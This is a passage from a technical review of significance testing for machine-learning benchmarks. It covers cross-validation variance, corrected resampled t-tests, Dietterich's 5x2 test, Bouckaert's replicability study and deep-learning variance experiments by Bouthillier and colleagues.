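With a single hold-out, using a separate split for each method doubles the standard error. With five folds, it makes no difference in the limit, because each method is tested on all 1,000 examples however the folds are drawn.

Nagler and colleagues nevertheless recommend separate splits for some tuning problems. When a search compares many settings on one validation set, an unlucky set can make a whole region of good settings look bad, and drawing a new split for each setting guards against that. In their tuning experiments, a single hold-out redrawn for every setting often led to final models as good as those from five-fold cross-validation. Their simulations also show that redrawing hurts when the candidates' losses are strongly correlated. The losses of a method and a slight modification of it are strongly correlated, so the advice to pair their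 scores still holds.

If K-fold cross-validation has the same variance for any number of folds, the best choice is as many folds as the compute budget allows, since larger training parts reduce the training-size bias. McAlinn and Takanashi reach a different answer because they charge each scheme for the uncertainty of a single fold. For squared error with symmetric noise, they show that the variance of the loss on m test examples is

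4 × (noise variance) × (model's mean squared distance from the truth) / m

after subtracting the part of the loss that comes from the noise itself. When the noise is not symmetric, the 4 becomes a 16 and the formula becomes an upper bound.

They also prove that an average of correlated folds never varies more than the most variable fold, so the bound still holds for K-fold cross-validation. However, it ignores the reduction in variance from averaging. With 1,000 examples and 20 folds, the bound divides by 50, the size of one fold, although the average covers all 1,000 examples. The rule therefore favours fewer folds than the precision of the full average would justify. In their experiments with linear regression and random forests, the best number of folds varied with the dataset, the model and the assumed noise level.

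### Why the scores cannot supply their own error bar

A significance test also needs a trustworthy standard error, and Bengio and Grandvalet showed why K-fold cross-validation has trouble providing one. Take n examples in folds of m, and consider the n individual test errors. By symmetry, only three quantities describe how they vary together:

- σ², the variance of a single test error
- ω, the covariance of two errors in the same fold, which arises because one trained model made both
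- γ, the covariance of two errors in different folds, which arises because the training sets overlap and each fold's test examples serve as training examples for the others

The variance of the cross-validation average is

Var = σ²/n + ω(m − 1)/n + γ(n − m)/n

With 1,000 examples and ten folds, this is 0.001σ² + 0.099ω + 0.9γ. Ordinary variance formulas set ω and γ to zero and keep only the first term. But a covariance γ of a thousandth of σ², too small to notice in any pair of errors, would add 0.0009σ², or 90% of the first term.

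The proof that no unbiased estimator exists is short. An estimator that works for every distribution has to be a sum of products of pairs of errors, since the variance itself involves nothing else. If μ is the average error, the expected value of any such sum has the form

a(σ² + μ²) + b(ω + μ²) + c(γ + μ²)

To match the variance formula, a, b and c must equal 1/n, (m − 1)/n and (n − m)/n, which add up to 1. But they must add up to 0 to cancel the unknown μ², so no estimator can do both.

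One run of cross-validation produces one average, and a single value gives no information about how much that average would vary across datasets. Bengio and Grandvalet point out that reshuffling the folds and running again does not help, because the new average comes from the same dataset. Leave-one-out and two-fold cross-validation have the same problem. Nadeau and Bengio had already proved a similar result for repeated random splits.

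A biased estimator may still be good enough if the bias is small, which depends on the problem. Bengio and Grandvalet measured the three components for linear regression with 30 inputs and ten folds. With clean data, γ mattered a great deal in small samples, while σ² accounted for most of the variance in large ones. When 5% of the examples were outliers, γ contributed about as much as σ² even with 20 examples per input, so ignoring the overlap would miss about half the variance.

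### The corrected resampled t-test

The usual t-test on split scores takes the K paired differences, computes their sample variance S², and uses S²/K as the variance of their average. This goes wrong because S² measures only how the splits of one dataset differ from each other. Its expected value is V(1 − ρ), which leaves out the part of the variance that all the splits have in common. Dividing the true variance of the average by this expected value shows what the multiplier should be:

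V[ρ + (1 − ρ)/K] / [V(1 − ρ)] = 1/K + ρ/(1 − ρ)

Nadeau and Bengio substitute the test fraction for ρ. If the training and test parts have n_train and n_test examples, then ρ = n_test/(n_train + n_test), and ρ/(1 − ρ) simplifies to n_test/n_train. The corrected resampled t-test divides the average difference by

√[(1/K + n_test/n_train) × S²]

and compares the result with the t distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom.

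For an 80/20 split, n_test/n_train is 0.25. The table compares the two multipliers and continues the earlier case of two related methods and 1,000 examples, where S is about 1.26 points.

| Random splits | Uncorrected multiplier | Corrected multiplier | Observed gap that reaches significance, corrected test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 2.4 points |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 1.7 points |
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 1.3 points |
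| Unlimited | 0 | 0.25 | 1.2 points |

The uncorrected multiplier falls towards zero as the number of splits grows, so a researcher can make any difference significant by running enough splits. If ρ were 0.2, the uncorrected standard error at 50 splits would be too small by a factor of 3.7, and a nominal 5% test would find a difference between two equally good algorithms more than half the time. The test supports conclusions only about the possible splits of this one dataset, a limitation that Hothorn and colleagues acknowledged for their out-of-bootstrap test.

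The corrected multiplier never falls below n_test/n_train. For an 80/20 split, the average gap must therefore be at least 0.98 times the standard deviation of the split differences to be significant, however many splits there are. Going from 5 to 50 splits gives the corrected test considerably more power, partly because it estimates S² more reliably, but further splits add almost none.

Out-of-bootstrap testing does not fit this derivation exactly, because the derivation assumes training and test parts of fixed size that divide the dataset without duplicates. The argument about common test examples still holds approximately. With 1,000 examples, two test parts of about 368 have about 135 examples in common, which gives a correlation of 0.368 and a minimum multiplier of 0.368/0.632 = 0.58. This is equivalent to using the number of distinct training examples, about 632, as the training size.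 Using the nominal size of 1,000 instead would give 0.37 and a standard error about 20% too small when K is large.

The larger minimum does not make out-of-bootstrap testing less powerful, because each score averages over more test examples and S is smaller. By this approximation, its variance again has a floor of σ²/1,000 and approaches it in fewer repetitions than with 80/20 splits. After ten repetitions, the variance is 17% above the floor, compared with 40% for 80/20 splits. Out-of-bootstrap testing has the drawback of the training-size bias.

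Nadeau and Bengio call their approximation "gross" but defend it as better than assuming no correlation. If the true correlation is higher than the test fraction, the significance test produces too many false positives. If it is lower, the test misses too many real differences.

They also proposed a method that avoids guessing ρ:

1. Split the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Run the whole resampling procedure separately in each half.
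3. Take half the squared difference between the two averages. Because the halves are independent, this is an unbiased estimate of the variance for a dataset half the size.
4. Repeat with new halves and average the estimates.

With 1,000 examples and test parts of 100, the procedure trains on 400 examples at a time instead of 900. Nadeau and Bengio argue, without proof, that the variance is usually higher at smaller training sizes, so the estimate tends to be too high. Using M different halvings also adds 2MK fits for each method.

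### Which error cross-validation estimates

A valid test also needs a clearly defined quantity to test. In *Cross-validation*, Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) showed that for ordinary linear regression, the cross-validation score estimates the algorithm's average error over many training sets better than it estimates the error of the final model trained on the whole dataset.

Their proof assumes a correct linear model with Gaussian noise of constant variance and squared-error loss. The final model's error depends only on its fitted coefficients, while the cross-validation score depends only on the residuals, the gaps between the outcomes and the fitted line. Once the inputs are fixed, the coefficients and residuals are independent, so the score carries no information about how good this particular fit is. If a colleague measured new outcomes for the same inputs and ran cross-validation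 on those, that score would estimate the first model's error just as well.

Bates and colleagues then let the number of inputs grow in proportion to the number of examples. In this setting, the correlation between the score and the final model's error tends to zero. The score's mean squared error is also larger as an estimate of the final model's error than as an estimate of the average error, by an amount of order 1/n, the same order as the variance. If the number of inputs stays fixed as the number of examples grows, the difference between the two targets becomes negligible. The result also covers bootstrap estimates and scoring a model on one split before refitting it on all the data.

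A benchmark that compares learning algorithms should estimate their average performance over training sets. The proof covers only linear regression, so its conclusion extends to neural networks only by analogy.

### A limit theorem for stable algorithms

Bayle, Bayle and colleagues (2020), in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, found conditions under which a simple test is valid in large samples. They chose a third target, the average true error of the K models that cross-validation trained, or the average true difference between the K pairs of models when comparing two methods.

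Their condition is about stability. Train on m examples, then swap one of them for a fresh example and train again. The loss on a new test example will change a little. Subtract the change in the model's overall average loss, square what remains, and average over datasets. The result, γ_loss, must shrink faster than σ²/n, where σ² is now the variance across test examples of the loss averaged over training sets. When it does, the cross-validation error behaves like the average of n independent terms, and

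√n × (cross-validation error − true average error) / σ

follows a standard normal distribution in the limit.

The estimate of σ² is the variance of the individual losses, or loss differences, within each test fold, averaged over the folds. In the running example this gives a standard error of √(0.04/1,000), or 0.63 points, so an observed gap of 1.24 points is significant at the two-sided 5% level after one ten-fold run. The corrected t-test reaches the same threshold only with an unlimited number of random splits.

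The result of Bayle and colleagues is consistent with the impossibility result of Bengio and Grandvalet, which concerns estimators that are unbiased for every distribution and at every sample size. Bayle and colleagues assume stability and need only a large-sample guarantee. They also treat the K trained models as given, which removes some of the uncertainty. If an algorithm uses random initialisation, the guarantee holds for the random choices made in that run. A significant result is therefore evidence of a difference between the models trained on this dataset, and a claim about the algorithms on other datasets needs a further step. Luo and Barber showed that this step is often difficult even when comparing the trained models is easy.

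Many algorithms satisfy the stability condition on their own, including stochastic gradient descent under suitable assumptions, nearest-neighbour methods and some ensembles. With small samples, the variance estimate can still be too low. Bates and colleagues simulated 90 examples with 1,000 inputs each and found that treating the individual test errors as independent underestimated the variance by a factor of 2.65.

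### How a comparison of two Lasso fits breaks the theorem

When two methods are nearly the same, their losses differ by very little, so the σ² of the comparison is tiny. The stability condition then becomes much harder to meet, because γ_loss has to be small relative to σ². Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2026), in *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, call this requirement relative stability and measure it by the ratio

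r = n × γ_loss / σ²

which must tend to zero as the training size n grows.

They proved that the requirement can fail for the Lasso, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients and sets some exactly to zero. They compared Lasso fits with penalties λ and λ + δ, where λ is typically of the order of √n and δ is a constant. The requirement can fail even with very favourable data, where the inputs are independent and Gaussian, the true relationship is linear and the noise is Gaussian, provided that at least one input has no real effect.

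| | σ² | γ_loss | Ratio r |
|---|---|---|---|
| One Lasso fit | stays above a positive constant | shrinks faster than 1/n | tends to 0 |
| Difference between two Lasso fits | shrinks at least as fast as 1/n² | shrinks no faster than 1/n^2.5 | grows at least as fast as √n |

The inputs with no real effect cause the failure. This is easiest to see in soft-thresholding, a close relative of the Lasso that Bayle, Janson and Mackey analysed first. It moves each ordinary least-squares coefficient towards zero by λ/n and sets to zero any that are smaller than λ/n in absolute value. For an input with a real effect, the two penalties give coefficients that differ by δ/n whatever the training set, so swapping a training example barely changes the comparison.

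For an input with no effect, the least-squares coefficient is pure noise of order 1/√n, the same order as the threshold. Swapping one training example moves the coefficient by about 1/n. Usually that changes nothing, but with probability about 1/√n the coefficient is close enough to the threshold to cross it, and the difference between the two fits then jumps by order 1/n. A squared jump of order 1/n² with probability about 1/√n gives the 1/n^2.5 in the table.

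Bayle, Janson and Mackey confirmed the result in simulations with ten inputs, six of which had no effect, and noise with a standard deviation of 10. They ran ten-fold cross-validation on datasets of 100 to 100,000 examples with λ = √n and δ = 1. For a single fit, the standardised error matched the normal distribution, and the confidence intervals contained the true value as often as they should. For the comparison, the errors still looked normal but were more spread out than the theorem predicts. The within-fold variance estimate was too small, so the intervals were too narrow, even on larger datasets. This also happened when an inner cross-validation chose the Lasso's penalty, as it would in practice.

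In the same paper's simulations, ridge regression, which shrinks coefficients smoothly and never sets them to zero, did pass the test, both alone and in comparisons. For a comparison, its γ_loss fell as 1/n⁴ while σ² fell as 1/n², so r tended to zero. Soft-thresholding also passed when all ten inputs had real effects.

For benchmarks, the worrying case is a method compared with a slight modification of itself, which is where half-point gains usually arise. The comparison may be unstable if the two methods' predictions converge as the training set grows. If they continue to disagree on 4% of items however much data they get, σ² does not vanish and ordinary stability is enough. Bayle, Janson and Mackey make no claim about algorithms other than the ones they studied. They advise researchers to verify relative stability before using a cross-validation test, but they describe finding easily checked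 conditions for it as an open problem.

Their fallback interval needs only individual stability. It combines separate 97.5% intervals for the two methods' errors into a 95% interval for the difference. The lower end is the first method's lower end minus the second's upper end, and the upper end is the first method's upper end minus the second's lower end. In large samples, this interval covers the true difference at least 95% of the time.

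Combining separate intervals for the two methods ignores the pairing between their results. For two methods with 90% accuracy on 1,000 examples, each separate interval extends 2.1 points either side, so the interval for the difference extends 4.3 points, compared with 1.2 points for the paired interval. It remains unknown whether a tighter interval is possible when a researcher knows only that each method is stable by itself.

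## Simulations that count the false alarms and missed improvements of each test

The variance formulas for overlapping splits rest on approximations, so researchers have also checked significance tests by simulation. They take two learning algorithms with a known true performance gap, draw a thousand or so datasets, run the test on each, and record the share of datasets on which it reports a difference. That share estimates the test's false-positive rate if the true gap is zero and its power otherwise. With a thousand datasets, the estimate of a 5% rate is accurate to within about 1.4 percentage points.

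Two algorithms almost never perform exactly equally, so to count false alarms, researchers either simulate two patterns of error with the same average or weaken the better of two real algorithms until they tie. A tie at one training size may not hold at another. A test's power is hard to interpret without its false-positive rate, since a test that always reported a difference would have a power of 100%.

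### Five tests on 300 examples

Dietterich worked with datasets of 300 examples and began with invented errors. His population has two equal halves. Algorithm A is wrong on, say, 5% of the first half and 15% of the second, and B is the other way round, so both have an error rate of 10%. If a dataset happens to contain too many examples from the first half, A looks better. He ran five tests at the 5% level:

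- McNemar's test on a single split, with two thirds of the examples for training and one third for testing
- a test for the difference of two proportions on the same split, which treats the two error rates as if they came from separate test sets
- the uncorrected t-test on 30 random splits of the same proportions
- the same t-test on the scores from ten folds
- a new test, the 5×2 cross-validated t-test

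The new test came out of an attempt to find out why the ten-fold t-test reported too many differences. The estimated spread between folds was only slightly too small, but the average gap was occasionally far off. Dietterich therefore replaced the average with the gap from a single fold:

1. Divide the dataset at random into two halves.
2. Train both algorithms on each half and test them on the other, which gives two gaps, p₁ and p₂.
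3. Compute s² = (p₁ − p₂)²/2 as an estimate of the variance.
4. Do this five times with fresh halves.
5. Divide the very first p₁ by the square root of the average of the five s² values, and compare the result with the t distribution with 5 degrees of freedom.

McNemar's test, the ten-fold t-test and the 5×2 test all had acceptable false-positive rates on the simulated errors, but the other two tests did not. To see why the difference-of-proportions test fails, suppose that A alone is wrong on 40 of 100 test items and B alone is wrong on the other 60. The test compares error rates of 40% and 60%, which differ by 2.8 standard errors, a significant difference. McNemar's test treats the same data as 100 coin tosses that came out 60 to 40. Its statistic is 3.61, just below the 3.84 needed for significance.

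The uncorrected t-test on random splits did much worse than the other tests, and Dietterich showed that its false-positive rate rises with the number of splits. According to the variance formula for overlapping splits, the rate should be about 7% after 10 splits, 11% after 30 and 24% after 100 when the error rates are 5% and 15%.

These figures understate the test's false-positive rate because the simulation drew errors independently for each split. Real algorithms tend to get the same examples wrong from split to split, which makes the results of different splits more alike. If the correlation between splits equals the test fraction of one third, the formula gives a false-positive rate of about 60% after 30 splits. Dietterich dropped this test before turning to real algorithms.

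For the second round he compared C4.5 decision trees with one-nearest-neighbour classification on an artificial problem, on recognising printed letters, and on predicting diabetes from medical records. Nearest neighbour was much better on the first two problems, so he distorted its distance measure until the algorithms performed equally well. On the diabetes data he made C4.5 commit random errors instead. Depending on the test, the algorithms trained on 270, 200 or 150 of the 300 examples, and he equalised their performance separately at each size.

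McNemar's test, the difference-of-proportions test and the 5×2 test kept their false-positive rates to the 5% target, but the ten-fold t-test's rate was as much as twice that.

To measure power, Dietterich reduced the handicap so that the algorithms truly differed in accuracy. The ten-fold t-test was by far the most powerful. Among the tests that kept false alarms to 5%, the 5×2 test was slightly more powerful than McNemar's but required ten times as much training. These tests detected a true gap of ten percentage points on the letter data only about a third of the time. On the diabetes data, where no gap exceeded 3.5 points, no test detected any gap more than 18% of the time. He recommended the 5×2 test for algorithms that a researcher can run ten times and McNemar's test for the rest, but called these conclusions tentative because they come from two algorithms and three problems.

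### Why the tests rank as they do

A rough calculation explains this ranking. It assumes 300 examples, with exactly one algorithm right on half of them, which is plausible for the letters because each algorithm is wrong more than 40% of the time. The table gives the observed gap each design needs for significance at the 5% level, assuming that an item's outcome doesn't depend on the training set. The column of test items shows how many separate items would give an equally precise estimate.

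| Test | Fits per method | Training examples | Equivalent test items | Observed gap needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| McNemar, a third held out | 1 | 200 | 100 | 14.9 points |
| McNemar, half held out | 1 | 150 | 150 | 12.0 points |
| 5×2 t-test | 10 | 150 | 150 | 14.8 points |
| Corrected resampled t-test, 15 splits of 90/10 | 15 | 270 | about 190 | 11.1 points |
| Ten-fold t-test | 10 | 270 | 300 | 9.2 points |
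| McNemar on the pooled results of ten folds | 10 | 270 | 300 | 8.3 points |

The 5×2 test requires nearly the same gap between methods to reach significance as McNemar's test on a one-third hold-out. It measures the gap on 150 items instead of 100, but with only 5 degrees of freedom its threshold is 2.57 standard errors instead of 1.96, which nearly cancels the benefit of the extra items. It trains ten models per method and uses nine of them only to estimate the variance.

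The ten-fold t-test looks better than McNemar's test partly because it has too many false positives, which raises its detection rate for any gap. But most of the gain probably comes from a real advantage, which is that it tests on all 300 examples. For a true gap of ten points, McNemar's test has a calculated power of about 25%. Loosening its threshold until its false-positive rate was 10% would raise that to about 35%, while the ten-fold test reaches nearly 60%.

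None of the simulations discussed here tried the test in the last row. After one run of ten-fold cross-validation, every example has exactly one result for each method, so a researcher can count the examples that only one method got right across the whole dataset and apply McNemar's test to the totals. This test is close to the interval for which Bayle and colleagues proved a limit theorem, and it depends on the same stability condition. When errors in different folds are correlated, the test's threshold is too low, as it is for the ten-fold t-test.

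### What the corrected tests gained

Nadeau and Bengio simulated the two tests that they had derived, the corrected resampled t-test and the test that estimates the variance from independent halves of the dataset, which they call the conservative Z. They compared them with the uncorrected t-test, a single-split test closely related to McNemar's, and the 5×2 test. They ran every test at the 10% level, not the usual 5%, and drew 1,000 datasets for each setting from three kinds of problem:

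- predicting a number, either by the average of the training outcomes or by a fitted line, from 200 or 2,000 examples
- telling apart two overlapping clouds of points, with a decision tree or a linear rule, from 200 or 2,000 examples
- recognising letters, with a tree or a handicapped nearest-neighbour rule, from 300 examples

Every test in this comparison used half the data for training, because the 5×2 test does. The single-split test used the other half for testing. The resampling tests averaged over 15 splits and ran in two versions. One tested on the whole remaining half each time, while the other tested on a tenth of the data and left 40% unused.

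The uncorrected t-test had a false-positive rate far above 10% in every setting. The corrected test was usually close to the target, and its misses were in the direction that the measured correlation predicted. For a single tree's error on the two-cloud problem with 90/10 splits, the correlation was about 0.11 to 0.19, while the correction assumes 0.10. By the formula, a correlation of 0.17 raises the false-positive rate of a nominal 10% test to about 18%. For the gap between two methods, the correlation was lower, at 0.05 to 0.12, so the assumption was about right or conservative in comparisons.

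The single-split and 5×2 tests usually had acceptable false-positive rates, but in some comparisons the rates were clearly above 10%. Dietterich had never seen McNemar's test exceed its target. One likely reason for the difference is that Nadeau and Bengio tested on half the data and Dietterich on a third. A single-split test ignores the variance that comes from the choice of training set, and that variance is a larger share of the total when the test set is larger.

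They found that the single-split test, the 5×2 test and the two corrected tests with 40% of the data thrown away had fairly similar power when their false-positive rates were comparable. If anything, the single-split test was the most powerful and the 5×2 test the least. With a half-and-half split, these two tests measure the gap on the same number of items, but the 5×2 test has a higher threshold for significance. The 5×2 test was slightly more powerful in Dietterich's experiments because the single-split test there held out only a third of the data.

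The corrected tests that used all the data were much more powerful than the single-split test when their false-positive rates matched. The clearest case was the error of a single method that predicts the average. There, the correlation between half-and-half splits was close to the assumed 0.5, so fifteen splits cut the variance nearly in half and the gap needed for significance by about a fifth.

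For comparisons between two methods, the gain was smaller. On the letters data, the correlation between half-and-half splits was roughly 0.18, far below the assumed 0.5, so the corrected test used a standard error that was too large. By the formula, it needed an observed gap of about 1.65 single-split standard errors at the 10% level, the same as the single-split test. Because the average over 15 splits is less than half as variable as a single split's result, the corrected test is less likely than the single-split test to detect a true gap below that threshold and more likely to detect one above it. This matches Nadeau and Bengio's description, in which the full-data tests start with less power than the others and catch up as the gap grows. For 80% power, the smallest detectable difference is about 15% smaller than with the single split.

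They also varied the number of 90/10 splits. Increasing it from 5 to 10 gave about half the gain in power of increasing it from 5 to 25, and they recommend 15. The conservative Z had similar power to the corrected t-test where their false-positive rates agreed, and in the first comparison its false-positive rate was the closest to target of all the tests. But with 15 splits and 10 halvings, it needs 315 fits per method, compared with 15 for the corrected t-test.

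Nadeau and Bengio also point out a defect in the 5×2 test. The first p₁ appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so the statistic would not follow the stated t distribution even if all ten gaps were independent. Leaving the first pair out of the variance fixes this but removes one degree of freedom.

### Repeating the test on new splits of the same data

The result of a resampling test also depends on how the data happen to be shuffled, a source of randomness that a fixed test set avoids. Two researchers comparing the same two algorithms on the same 300 examples can reach opposite conclusions because they shuffled the data differently. *Estimating Replicability of Classifier Learning Experiments* (Bouckaert, 2004) defines replicability as the probability that two runs of an experiment on one dataset, with different random splits, lead to the same conclusion. If a test reports a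 difference on a share q of the possible shuffles, its replicability is q² + (1 − q)². This is never below 50%, and it is 68% when q = 20%.

Bouckaert compared C4.5 with naive Bayes on 1,000 datasets of 300 examples from each of four artificial sources. The algorithms perform equally well on the first source, and C4.5 is better by 2.8, 5.8 and 11.3 points on the others. All tests ran at the 5% level. The first four rows use a rank test, which uses the order of the score gaps instead of their exact sizes, and the last row uses a t-test. The final column gives replicability for the source with the lowest average, as a plain probability converted back from his rescaled figures, which run from 0 to 100%.

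| Scores given to the test | False positives | Power, 2.8 points | Power, 5.8 points | Power, 11.3 points | Chance of same verdict on a repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random splits | 14.8% | 27.9% | 48.0% | 95.7% | 67% |
| One ten-fold run | 11.0% | 23.2% | 45.8% | 97.5% | 73% |
| All 100 scores from ten ten-fold runs | 55.2% | 71.5% | 88.0% | 100% | 81% |
| The ten run averages | 59.8% | 78.9% | 90.2% | 100% | 78% |
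| Ten sorted averages, t-test | 4.5% | 21.1% | 51.7% | 99.6% | 91% |

With random splits, repeating the test on the same data gives the opposite verdict one time in three. Ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation make the verdict more stable, but treating the 100 scores as independent raises the false positive rate above 50%. Bouckaert kept the ten runs but sorted the ten score gaps within each run from highest to lowest. He then averaged the ten highest gaps, one from each run, then the ten second-highest, and so on, and ran an ordinary t-test on the ten averages.

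The average of these ten numbers is the average of all 100 scores, so it has the precision of ten runs. Their spread is close to the spread within a single run, so the additional runs do not count as new data in the test. The method is therefore almost the same as the corrected resampled t-test. With 100 scores from 90/10 splits, the corrected test needs an average gap of about 0.69 times the standard deviation of the scores to reach significance, and the sorted version needs about 0.7 times. Bouckaert concludes that his scheme needs no variance correction, and this calculation suggests that sorting the scores already has the effect of one.

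The sorted test had fewer than half the false positives of a single ten-fold run and about the same power. Bouckaert also varied the class balance, the number of classes, the number of runs and the pair of algorithms, and the false-positive rate never exceeded its target by more than one percentage point. The intervals around the rates in the table are mostly less than half a point wide, which must be too narrow. Reshuffling each dataset ten times does not make up for having only 1,000 datasets, which leave an uncertainty of more than a point on a 5% rate. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish the sorted t-test from the sorted rank test, which had 4.1% false positives and nearly the same power.

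Bouckaert did not include a fixed test set, but its power can be roughly estimated. A power of 52% at a gap of 5.8 points implies that exactly one of the two algorithms is right on about a fifth of the items. McNemar's test on 100 held-out items would then detect that gap about a quarter of the time. At 300 examples, ten runs of ten-fold cross-validation would therefore roughly double the power, but would require 100 fits per method.

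The same instability appears on real data. Bouckaert compared naive Bayes, C4.5 and nearest neighbour in pairs on 27 datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection of mostly small tables, and repeated the sorted t-test ten times for each pair on each dataset. The ten runs did not all agree in 11 of the 81 comparisons. For C4.5 against nearest neighbour on the breast-cancer data, four runs found a difference and six did not, so a researcher who ran the test once could have reported either result.

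A test can be highly replicable and still be wrong. The test on all 100 scores gave the same result four times out of five, but when the algorithms were equal, it wrongly reported a difference more than half the time. Testing a deterministic algorithm on a fixed test set has a replicability of 100% because nothing is reshuffled, but the result depends just as much on which examples the dataset happened to contain.

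### Ties that hold at only one training size

Dietterich assumed that the gap in error between two algorithms changes slowly with training-set size, since no resampling test can train on the full dataset. Nadeau and Bengio measured the gap at two sizes and found that it changed a good deal in some of their settings. The table shows the tree's lead over the other algorithm, in points of error.

| Problem | Examples | Tree's lead when training on half | Tree's lead when training on nine tenths |
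|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, milder handicap for nearest neighbour | 300 | −2.4 | 0.1 |
| Letters, stronger handicap | 300 | −0.1 | 3.1 |
| Two clouds, linear rule as rival | 2,000 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

In the second row, a 5×2 test that found no difference would be right about algorithms trained on 150 examples but would miss a three-point lead at 270. The same happens in the third row at 2,000 examples, where the missed lead is about the size that benchmark papers report. So a test with a perfect false-positive rate can still give the wrong answer to a researcher who cares about the larger training size.

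The gaps in these experiments were mostly between 2 and 15 points, much larger than the half-point gains at issue on mature benchmarks. With 300 examples, none of the tests can detect a half-point gain. If two closely related methods disagree on 4% of items, they will disagree on about four items in a hold-out of 100. Even if the new method were correct on all four, McNemar's statistic would be 2.25, below the threshold. The largest simulated size, 2,000 examples, is also too small to detect a half-point gain reliably, even if all the examples are used for testing.

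Decision trees, nearest neighbour, naive Bayes and linear regression have no internal randomness, unlike neural networks, whose scores vary with initial weights and data order. Two splits do not share this variation, which lowers the correlation between their scores. Averaging over more splits therefore removes more variation than it did for the learners of 1998.

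## The 2021 experiments on deep-learning pipelines behind the out-of-bootstrap recommendation

Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much the data split, the random steps in training and the tuning search each change a deep network's benchmark score. That work led them to recommend out-of-bootstrap splits over fixed test sets.

### Five tasks and 200 seeds per source of variation

| Task | Examples | Model |
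|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, classifying small images | 60,000 | VGG11, a convolutional network |
| PascalVOC, labelling every pixel of an image | 2,913 | a segmentation network pre-trained on ImageNet |
| SST-2, judging the sentiment of film reviews | about 68,000 | BERT, a pre-trained language model |
| RTE, deciding whether one text implies another | about 2,500 | BERT |
| MHC, predicting how strongly peptides bind to an immune protein | several public collections | a network with one hidden layer |

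For each task, Bouthillier and colleagues fixed the hyperparameters at reasonable values. They trained 200 times, changing the seed for one source of variation, such as the initial weights, and holding every other seed constant. For the data, each new seed drew a new out-of-bootstrap split. They also trained 200 times with every seed fixed to measure the numerical noise from hardware and software, which they could not eliminate for the segmentation task.

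The experiments measured the variation from tuning separately, using random search, Bayesian optimisation and a grid search whose range was shifted slightly at random. Each method was used for 20 independent searches of up to 200 trials. In most cases the spread between searches levelled off before 50 trials, so longer searches over the same settings would not have made the scores more repeatable.

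Changing the data split caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much. Changing the order of the training examples and repeating the tuning each caused about as much variance as changing the weights. Half the variance is still about 70% of the standard deviation.

On the three classification tasks, a simple binomial model explained most of the effect of the split. The model treats each test item as a biased coin toss and ignores any change in the trained network. At 90% accuracy on 10,000 test images, it gives a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. At 70% accuracy on 250 test examples, a tenth of RTE, it gives 2.9 points. So most of the variance between splits was evaluation noise, which a larger test set would also reduce.

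The 2021 experiments measured the variance of one pipeline's score, whereas a benchmark claim concerns the difference between two. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine Learning Algorithms* (Raste, Singh and colleagues, 2022) also found that scores varied more with the data split than with the model seed, using four tables of data and 50 seeds of each kind for each algorithm. On California house prices, the interquartile range of a random forest's squared error was 0.0155 across splits and 0.0017 across model seeds. For a neural network, the ranges were 0.0158 and 0.0050. But on the paper's bicycle-rental data, the same splits were easy or hard for every algorithm compared. Much of the variance between splits therefore cancels when two methods share their splits, and the 2021 figures do not show how much remains.

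Bouthillier and colleagues also compared the variance with results on Papers with Code, a site that collected published scores. The standard deviation of a single score was of the same order of magnitude as the published improvements, and some of the claimed improvements were within the range of this variation. The average published improvement was about two standard deviations.

### Tuning once or tuning on every split

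The most thorough way to estimate a pipeline's performance is to repeat the whole process k times, each time with a new data split, a new tuning search of T trials and new training seeds. This takes about k × T fits. A faster method tunes once and reuses the chosen settings for all k repetitions, which takes about k + T fits. With 100 repetitions and 200 trials, the full method takes about 20,000 fits and the faster one about 300. Bouthillier and colleagues measured 1,070 hours for the full method and 21 hours for the faster one.

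Using one tuning search for all runs gives a less precise estimate because every score depends on the outcome of that search. The scores are therefore correlated, and the variance formula for overlapping splits also applies. Varying more sources of randomness between runs makes the average more stable because the scores become less correlated, so averaging removes more of the variation.

To measure the precision, they repeated the low-compute version 20 times with different starting seeds and compared its spread with the full version's. The last column below gives the correlation that the formula implies at 100 runs.

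| What changes between the 100 runs | Number of full repetitions with the same precision | Implied correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Initial weights only | about 2 at best | 0.5 or more |
| Data split only | 2 to 10, depending on the task | 0.5 to 0.09 |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task | 0.5 to 0 |

Deep-learning researchers commonly used one split, one tuning search and several seeds. A hundred runs that differed only in their seeds estimated performance no more precisely than about two full repetitions, which is the strongest evidence in the experiments for re-drawing splits.

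The 51-fold saving in compute time compares equal numbers of runs, but the two versions are not equally precise. One full repetition takes about 10.7 hours, so two take about 21 hours, as long as 100 runs of the faster version. On a task where those 100 runs are only as precise as two full repetitions, the faster version saves no time. Where they are as precise as ten, it takes a fifth of the time. The faster version matched the full version's precision only on the MHC task, where tuning added little variance.

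### A rule based on how often A wins

Bouthillier and colleagues then asked when a researcher should conclude that algorithm A beats algorithm B. They proposed a rule based on P(A > B), the probability that A scores higher than B in a single run of each:

1. Run both algorithms on k splits, using the same split and, where possible, the same seeds for each pair of runs.
2. Compute the share of pairs in which A scores higher.
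3. Resample the k pairs with replacement many times and recompute the share each time. The middle 95% of these values form a confidence interval.
4. Conclude that A is better if the lower end of the interval is above 0.5 and the upper end is above 0.75.

The condition on the lower end makes the result statistically significant. The condition on the upper end is meant to make it "meaningful", and its threshold of 0.75 was chosen because it separated noise from published improvements on the five tasks. The recommended 29 runs of each algorithm come from a standard formula, for a 5% false-positive rate and 95% power when P(A > B) is 0.75.

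With 29 pairs, the second condition, which requires only that the data leave 0.75 possible, has no effect in practice. The lower end of the interval exceeds 0.5 only if A wins at least 20 pairs, and the upper end is then about 0.86. An algorithm that truly wins 60% of the time would therefore meet both conditions about one time in five. The second condition starts to exclude results only beyond roughly 60 pairs.

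The figure of 29 is also too low for this rule. It comes from a formula for the Mann–Whitney test, which compares every score of A with every score of B, but the rule compares only matched pairs. If A truly wins 75% of the time, it has an 83% chance of winning at least 20 of 29 pairs. Reaching 95% takes about 50 pairs.

Bouthillier and colleagues estimated error rates by simulating scores from normal distributions with the variances they had measured, using 50 splits. Rules based on averages required a lead of two standard deviations, which was the average published improvement.

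| Rule | Reports a difference where none exists | Misses a meaningful difference |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each algorithm | about 10% | about 75% |
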